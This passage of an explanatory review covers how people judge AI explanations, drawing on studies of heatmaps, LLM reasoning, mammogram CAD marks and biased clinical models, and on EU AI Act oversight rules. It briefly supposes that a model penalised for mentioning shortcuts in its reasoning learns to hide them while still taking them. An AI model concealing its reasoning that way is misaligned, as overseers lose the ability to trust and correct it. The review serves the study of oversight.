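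Fluency is a likely reason, since an explanation written for a reader is usually tidier than raw reasoning. Palod and colleagues suggest that models learn to write satisfying explanations from training on human approval. One-sidedness could also make an explanation more convincing, however easy it is to read. The study did not vary fluency and one-sidedness separately, and nothing in it suggests that the one-sided explanations were more conspicuous.

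People were also more likely to accept an answer when they found its reasoning text helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the text unhelpful. The text may have persuaded them, or they may have called it helpful because they already believed the answer.

### Asking people to rate faithfulness

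In his master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (2026), Umair Aziz asked people directly how faithful explanations were. Eight participants judged 100 examples of hate speech detection, each shown with a classifier's label alone and with three kinds of explanation by a GPT model. One kind also drew on SHAP scores for the importance of individual words. The participants gave 9,600 ratings of plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness.

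Rated faithfulness had almost no correlation with what the thesis calls actual faithfulness (below 0.03 in every condition). This is weak evidence that people can't recognise faithful explanations, because the measure of actual faithfulness is poor. It relies on words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the correct label in the HateXplain dataset. The classifier may have used other words, so Aziz in effect measured plausibility.

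The result is therefore harder to reconcile with the belief account than with faithfulness. If people approve of explanations that match human reasons, their ratings should have risen with the overlap. The ratings may have failed to rise because the raters' reasons differed from the annotators', or because people can describe the same reasons in different words.

Participants also trusted the system almost as much when the label was wrong as when it was right. Aziz concludes that fluent language strongly influences credibility. But he compared explanations with bare labels, not fluent explanations with clumsy ones, so people may simply have liked having an explanation.

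A 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise, gives a more direct result. When people saw each of a model's responses on its own, they found those with genuine and unfaithful explanations equally trustworthy. This fits the idea that readers cannot see unfaithfulness in a single explanation, but it gives little evidence about which visible cues they use instead.

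### Length

When someone reads an explanation by itself, its length is not salience in the usual sense, because there are no shorter ones beside it for it to stand out from. A longer explanation does take up more of the screen, much as a longer word has more red behind it in a text heatmap. Fluency should favour short explanations, since longer ones take more effort to read. If people prefer long explanations, they may be treating length as a sign of knowledge or care, which would make it a cue to plausibility.

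Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. They did not compare people's confidence with the faithfulness of the explanations.

Longer answers do not always make people more accepting. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion to a wrong one that the reasoning did not support.

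People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium answers give readers enough to think about without overwhelming them. But they did not test the same answer at different lengths, and each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers on average, so some errors may have been easier to notice regardless of length. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

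Participants in the study tended to accept the model's conclusion even when it contradicted the reasoning above it, although some noticed that the conclusion had been switched. They were judging whether the response was correct, so this study does not test whether people judge explanations by their faithfulness either.

### Headings, plans and numbered parts

Formatting can make parts of a text stand out or make the whole easier to follow, so its effects may come from display salience or fluency. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions.

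| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
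| A reusable template, then a solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but evaluate plain step-by-step text better. The difference in preference is small, with 13 people preferring plans and 11 preferring plain text. People were also most willing to rely on plain text. The differences in false alarms, where someone reported an error in a solution that had none, probably amount to about three people.

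The differences in locating errors are larger. People found nearly all the planted errors in plain text, about 90% of those in solutions with ordered subproblems, and little more than half of those in solutions with a plan. Structure therefore does not always make errors much harder to find. The formats also differed in wording and length, so layout may not be responsible for the differences.

People more often chose plans when asked which format gave them confidence in a decision, perhaps because a plan looks thorough. Fluency doesn't explain this preference well, since they rated plain text easier to understand, at 4.12 out of 5 against 3.62 for text with a plan.

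The study also provides indirect evidence about content salience. People chose the step that led most directly to the final answer, and their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They should have agreed more if the same step had stood out to everyone and they had chosen it for that reason. They may still have responded to salience if different steps stood out to different people. Like the experiment on length, this one tested whether people could judge the written reasoning, not whether GPT-5 had reasoned that way.

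### Tone, references and examples

*Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study with 68 people, varied whether a model's reasoning expressed certainty, uncertainty or neither. Certainty cues increased trust and confidence in decisions. Correct reasoning also increased both, which suggests that people noticed more than tone, though "correct" here means factually correct, not faithful to the model. Readers probably take expressed certainty as information about the answer, which makes the explanation more plausible, but words like "definitely" could instead influence them by being conspicuous.

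References seem to have a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the sources are irrelevant or do not exist. It also reports that fluent, well-structured answers seem more trustworthy whether or not they are true.

Concrete examples are a better candidate for salience, because a vivid detail can stand out from general statements. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, one of which used better sources or covered more of the topic. The workers often commented that they trusted an answer because it gave specific examples, whether or not the examples were accurate. They also favoured answers that were clear or gave practical advice. An example can make an answer easier to understand as well as more vivid, so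 it is unclear from the comments whether the workers were responding to salience or fluency.

These preferences changed when people received relevant information. Without explanations, they judged the better answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. With truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps, they did so in 165. The notes bluntly identified problems, such as an answer having no traceable origin. Łajewska and Balog measured trust in answers of different quality, but their result suggests that surface cues matter less when readers have direct evidence about what they are judging.

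### Text about a different case

A placebo explanation contains no useful information about the case. It is the written counterpart of a random heatmap, and it can be as long and fluent as a real explanation. If it affects reviewers as much as the real explanation does, the content of the real explanation probably wasn't responsible for the effect.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to estimate the size of the error in a model's prediction of a household's weekly electricity use. All the judges had the underlying data. Some also saw an explanation of that prediction, some saw an explanation of a different week's prediction, and the rest saw no explanation.

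| Explanation | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Real explanations significantly raised confidence, while the placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The two did not differ significantly from each other. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence. This is reasonable, but the data do not rule out a small effect of content.

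Human readers may behave similarly. Lukassen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as actionable ones. Fluency might explain this, as might a general expectation that explained decisions are better. Salience does not explain it well, since the placebo did not need to point to anything conspicuous.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues fed the electricity model false figures for past weeks, which made its predictions unreliable. AI judges noticed the problem in 30% of cases without an explanation and in 15% with one. The explanations were broadly faithful and accurately described which figures had influenced the prediction.

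## Evidence from working oversight and its consequences

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers or students who judged a few dozen cases each, and in several studies half of the AI's answers were wrong. A radiologist who reads screening images knows the subject far better and sees many more cases, few of which are abnormal. These differences could change how a reviewer responds to an explanation.

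### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may contain cancer. Like a heatmap, a CAD mark conspicuously directs the reader to one part of an image, though it doesn't explain a diagnosis. CAD research can therefore show how conspicuous marks affect readers in a realistic task.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, taught lay participants to find a real tumour superimposed on real mammograms. When the images had no marks on them, 24 people missed 0.7% of the tumours if half of the images contained one, but 10.2% if only 2% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. In British breast screening, fewer than 1% of mammograms contain a cancer.

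In the next experiment, another 24 people each searched 5,000 images, 100 of which contained the tumour. A red box surrounded the tumour in 60 of those 100, appeared elsewhere in 20 and was missing from the other 20. It also appeared on 1,170 of the 4,900 tumour-free images. Participants knew that the box would usually mark the tumour but could be wrong. A later experiment used several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's work. The table shows the percentage of cancers people missed when targets were rare.

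| Position of the red box | One kind of tumour | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Elsewhere in the image | 14.8 | 24.4 |
| No box | 25.8 | 16.3 |

People missed unmarked cancers far more often than marked ones in both experiments. Kunar and colleagues note that Russell and Kunar (2012) and Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found the same when people searched for a letter T among Ls.

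With one kind of tumour, a misplaced box was better than no box, though it should have been worse if boxes simply pulled attention away from the rest of the image. The likely reason is that tumours were about 12 times as common in images with a box, so it was sensible to search those images more carefully. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 (6.4%) contained a tumour, compared with 20 (0.5%) of the 3,750 without one. Response times fit this explanation, as people spent 748 milliseconds on tumour-free images with a box and 669 on those without.

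People missed 25.8% of the tumours in unmarked images, while the group that never saw boxes missed 10.2%. Kunar and colleagues attribute such misses to over-reliance on CAD, but the rarity of tumours in unmarked images may also explain why the rate was so high. The low-prevalence effect alone could raise the miss rate when the chance of a tumour falls from 2% to 0.5%.

For several kinds of mass, people did worse with a misplaced box than with no box. They also reported a mass in 47.0% of mass-free images with a box, compared with 32.2% of those without. The box apparently led them to see a mass inside it and overlook the real one. Its red colour may have contributed, but so may their belief that the box was usually right. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, attribute ending a search too soon to the relevance of the cue. Kunar and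 colleagues used only a red box, so their results can't separate salience from trust. That would require comparing a vivid box with an equally reliable faint one.

Evidence from radiologists is more limited. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which CAD marks seemed to reduce detection elsewhere in the image, but the study had few readers, and cancers were common. They also cite a multicentre trial in which one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers working independently. CAD may therefore help overall even if it makes readers miss some unmarked cancers.

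Professionals miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 images with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half contained cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

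Many experiments on explanations, including those by Palod et al. and Pafla et al., showed people equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers. If reviewers of AI output are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, as radiologists are with abnormalities, these experiments overestimate the share of errors reviewers would catch when the AI is usually right.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

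*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

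The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
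|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the data are compatible with no benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how one of the models had learned to predict a patient's age, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap marked bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the flaw to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

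These heatmaps were probably faithful, since they marked the parts of the X-ray that reveal age, but they were implausible as explanations of pneumonia. If clinicians had judged the model by how well its heatmap matched their own reasoning, they should have discounted the prediction, as González and colleagues' participants did when highlighted words made no sense to them. However, the experiment measured diagnoses, so clinicians may have disliked a heatmap and still followed the prediction, or hardly looked at the heatmap. The result is also weak evidence about salience because, although bones are bright in an X-ray, nobody saw a comparable heatmap on a duller region.

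After seeing heatmaps, nearly all the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study noticed that a classifier might be relying on snow. But the students had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them about the classifier. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians about the patient, and Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know this has little reason to treat an odd heatmap as a warning. Knowing how models fail may therefore protect reviewers more than knowing medicine does, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

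Specialists gained little from heatmaps in other work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not significant and could have come from looking at the scans again.

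However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding. The survey did not test whether the heatmaps improved their decisions. Only eight of the studies the paper reviewed (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

Medical training was not enough to protect clinicians from a biased model in these studies, even when a heatmap revealed the bias. The studies cannot show how much expertise helps, because none of them gave experts and novices the same explanations.

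### What happens when people select explanations by approval

Approval also matters before an explanation reaches a reviewer. Developers can use people's ratings to choose between explanation methods, or to train a model to write explanations that people like. Herman's worry about such selection depends on four premises:

1. The available explanations differ in faithfulness and in visible properties such as plausibility, fluency and salience.
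2. Developers keep the explanations that people approve of, or train models to produce more like them.
3. Approval depends mainly on the visible properties and only weakly on faithfulness.
4. The visible properties that people like are not reliable signs of faithfulness.

If all four hold, selection strengthens the visible properties and does little for faithfulness. It may even reduce it.

Heatmap methods often give different explanations of the same output. Developers routinely train language models on human approval but rarely ask people to rate faithfulness separately. In the PASTA ratings, trust and faithfulness had a correlation of at most 0.11, which supports the claim that approval depends only weakly on faithfulness.

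The claim about reliable signs is the easiest to dispute, because whether it holds depends on the task. For example, Liu and colleagues found that making heatmaps resemble human gaze generally improved the heatmaps' faithfulness in a vehicle task, but not in an image-labelling task.

Some arithmetic shows how much selection might achieve. Suppose approval and faithfulness both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$. If a developer picks the most approved of $n$ explanations, the expected gain in faithfulness, in standard deviations, is

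$$\Delta F = r \, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten explanations, $m_{10}$ is about 1.54. With $r = 0.11$, the gain is 0.17 standard deviations, whereas picking by faithfulness itself would gain 1.54. Selection by approval would then waste most of an opportunity without making explanations less faithful.

Optimising explanations for approval reduces their faithfulness if approval and faithfulness are negatively correlated. It can also reduce faithfulness if developers optimise so hard that they produce explanations unlike those they measured, as in one of Kazmierczak and colleagues' two examples.

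In an invented case, a classifier labels 100 photographs "husky", relying on the snow in 60 and on the dog's face in 40. Explanation method A always marks the region the classifier relied on, and method B always marks the face. Reviewers approve of 90% of heatmaps that mark the face and 30% of those that mark the snow.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps on the snow | 60 | 0 |
| Heatmaps on the face | 40 | 100 |
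| Faithful heatmaps | 100 | 40 |
| Approved heatmaps | 54 | 90 |

A developer who goes by approval will choose method B and lose 60 faithful heatmaps, a loss the approval figures don't show. The figures would be the same if reviewers approved of faces because faces are conspicuous, so the argument holds whether approval depends on salience, plausibility or some other visible property.

Evidence about the classifier can reverse the developer's choice of method. Suppose reviewers first see the classifier mislabel several huskies that are not standing in snow. They then approve 80% of the heatmaps that highlight the snow and 40% of those that highlight the face, so method A gets 64 approvals and method B gets 40. The developer still selects the method with more approvals, but approval now depends partly on faithfulness.

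Penalties on a model's written reasoning can also reduce faithfulness. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined there as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

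The Act treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These oversight rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards,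 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 14 sets no standard for the quality of explanations. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account when enabling overseers to interpret output correctly. It does not require providers to show that a heatmap is faithful or to test whether overseers understand it. A regulator could argue that nobody can interpret an output correctly using a misleading explanation, but the text does not settle this.

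Automation bias also differs from misjudging an explanation. A clinician may see that a heatmap highlighting the bones makes no sense and still accept the diagnosis, or may approve of an unfaithful heatmap and still reject the diagnosis for good reasons.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and point out that automation bias is the only one it names. They argue that the article divides responsibility badly. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the people affected by it work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider does not control their working conditions or motivation, which contribute to the bias. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

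Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators can enforce the awareness requirement. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator usually has to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody does. In Lassiter's confession experiments, telling people about the camera bias often failed to remove it, so awareness may also be too weak a remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the Act should regulate the bias itself.

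### Reviewing without relying on approval

An organisation can use forward simulation, for example, to test whether explanations help its reviewers, rather than asking reviewers whether they like the explanations. This method checks whether reviewers who have studied explanations predict the model's output on new cases better than reviewers who have not.

Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task shows that this can work. Grad-CAM produced a gain of 21 points in that task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, an organisation would need about 70 predictions from each group, provided the predictions are independent. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, incorrect heatmaps also showed up more clearly in people's predictions than in their ratings.

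Forward simulation requires reviewers to spend time predicting outputs that the organisation already knows. Explanations can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, as may have happened with Colin and colleagues' fox images. A poor score therefore shows that an explanation did not help people predict the model, but not why.

An organisation can test reviewers' vigilance by planting cases with known wrong outputs in their normal work and counting how many they catch. This also provides the known right answers that Laux and Ruschemeier say regulators often lack. The planted cases must be rare. Evans and colleagues, who used this method with radiologists, found that a special session full of cancers made the radiologists look more vigilant than they were in normal work.

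The method is slow because planted cases are rare. If one case in 100 is planted, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day for 20 days a month sees ten planted cases a month. If the reviewer misses about 30% of them, estimating the miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 planted cases, or eight months. Kunar and colleagues add that hospitals can ethically plant only a few cases, because the cases must not disrupt readers' normal work. Pooling results across reviewers shortens the wait but hides differences between them.

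In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. The researchers had secretly made the explanation wrong by shuffling how much each feature of the case had contributed. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons matched a plausible but rare clinical situation.

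That check makes the test easier to pass, because the planted explanations were implausible as well as unfaithful. A clinician could reject them using medical knowledge alone, without knowing what the model relied on. A harder test would use explanations that are plausible but wrong about the model, such as a heatmap on the husky's face when a deletion test shows that the classifier relied on the snow.

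An organisation can also test explanations for faithfulness before reviewers see them. It can run a deletion test on every explanation and withhold those that fail, which in the invented example would remove 60 of method B's 100 heatmaps. It can use randomisation tests to reject whole methods. The advantage of such tests is that they use information reviewers lack, namely how the model behaves when its input changes. Careful reading is probably a poor substitute, since even trained AI judges could tell little from the wording in Du and colleagues' tests.

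Such a filter can be unreliable because deletion and insertion tests can give contradictory results, and developers can tune explanations to pass whichever test the organisation uses. Faithful explanations may also fail to help people. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps, which highlighted bones, would probably have passed a deletion test, but the clinicians still followed the biased model. An organisation that filters explanations therefore also needs to check whether reviewers use the remaining ones, through planted errors or forward simulation.

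The order of review may also matter. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to examine a medical image before they see CAD marks. A reviewer who has already formed an opinion may be less likely to adopt the AI's answer just because it came first. But the paper also cites researchers who believe that an unaided first look has a drawback.

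### When the reviewer can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a good reply to much of this concern about faithfulness. It argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer, and that the explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and highlights one as its explanation. Finding a path may take a long time, but following the highlighted one takes seconds, and if it crosses no walls, the answer is right. The highlighting would be just as useful if the AI had found the path in some different way, or guessed. It also wouldn't matter whether the reviewer liked the path for its bright colour, as long as they followed it to the exit.

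The explanation doesn't always show whether the model's answer is right. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, another path may still exist, so the reviewer has to solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld therefore treat ease of checking as a matter of degree.

One paper compared 29 published results on decisions made with AI advice to see which explanations led to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. All five explanations that let people check the answer led to it. The other 24 did not clearly do so. In three of those, the team outperformed both the person and the AI, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

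The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the studies' results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. The tasks also differed in many other ways. Anyone can confirm the answer to a maze, but no explanation would let a reviewer confirm a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

Most heatmaps do not help a reviewer verify the model's answer. Highlighted words in a film review show what supposedly influenced the model but do not prove that the review is hostile, whereas a quoted passage from a trusted source can prove the answer to a factual question. A computer-aided detection (CAD) mark falls between the two. It makes a suspicious area easy to inspect, but a radiologist who inspects only that area has not checked the rest of the image.

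Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how it will behave elsewhere. Oversight often includes those tasks. A reviewer can confirm that a photograph shows a husky by looking at the dog, and a plausible heatmap highlighting the dog's face may make that quicker. But if the classifier relied on the snow, the reviewer would have no warning that it will also call a wolf in the snow a husky.
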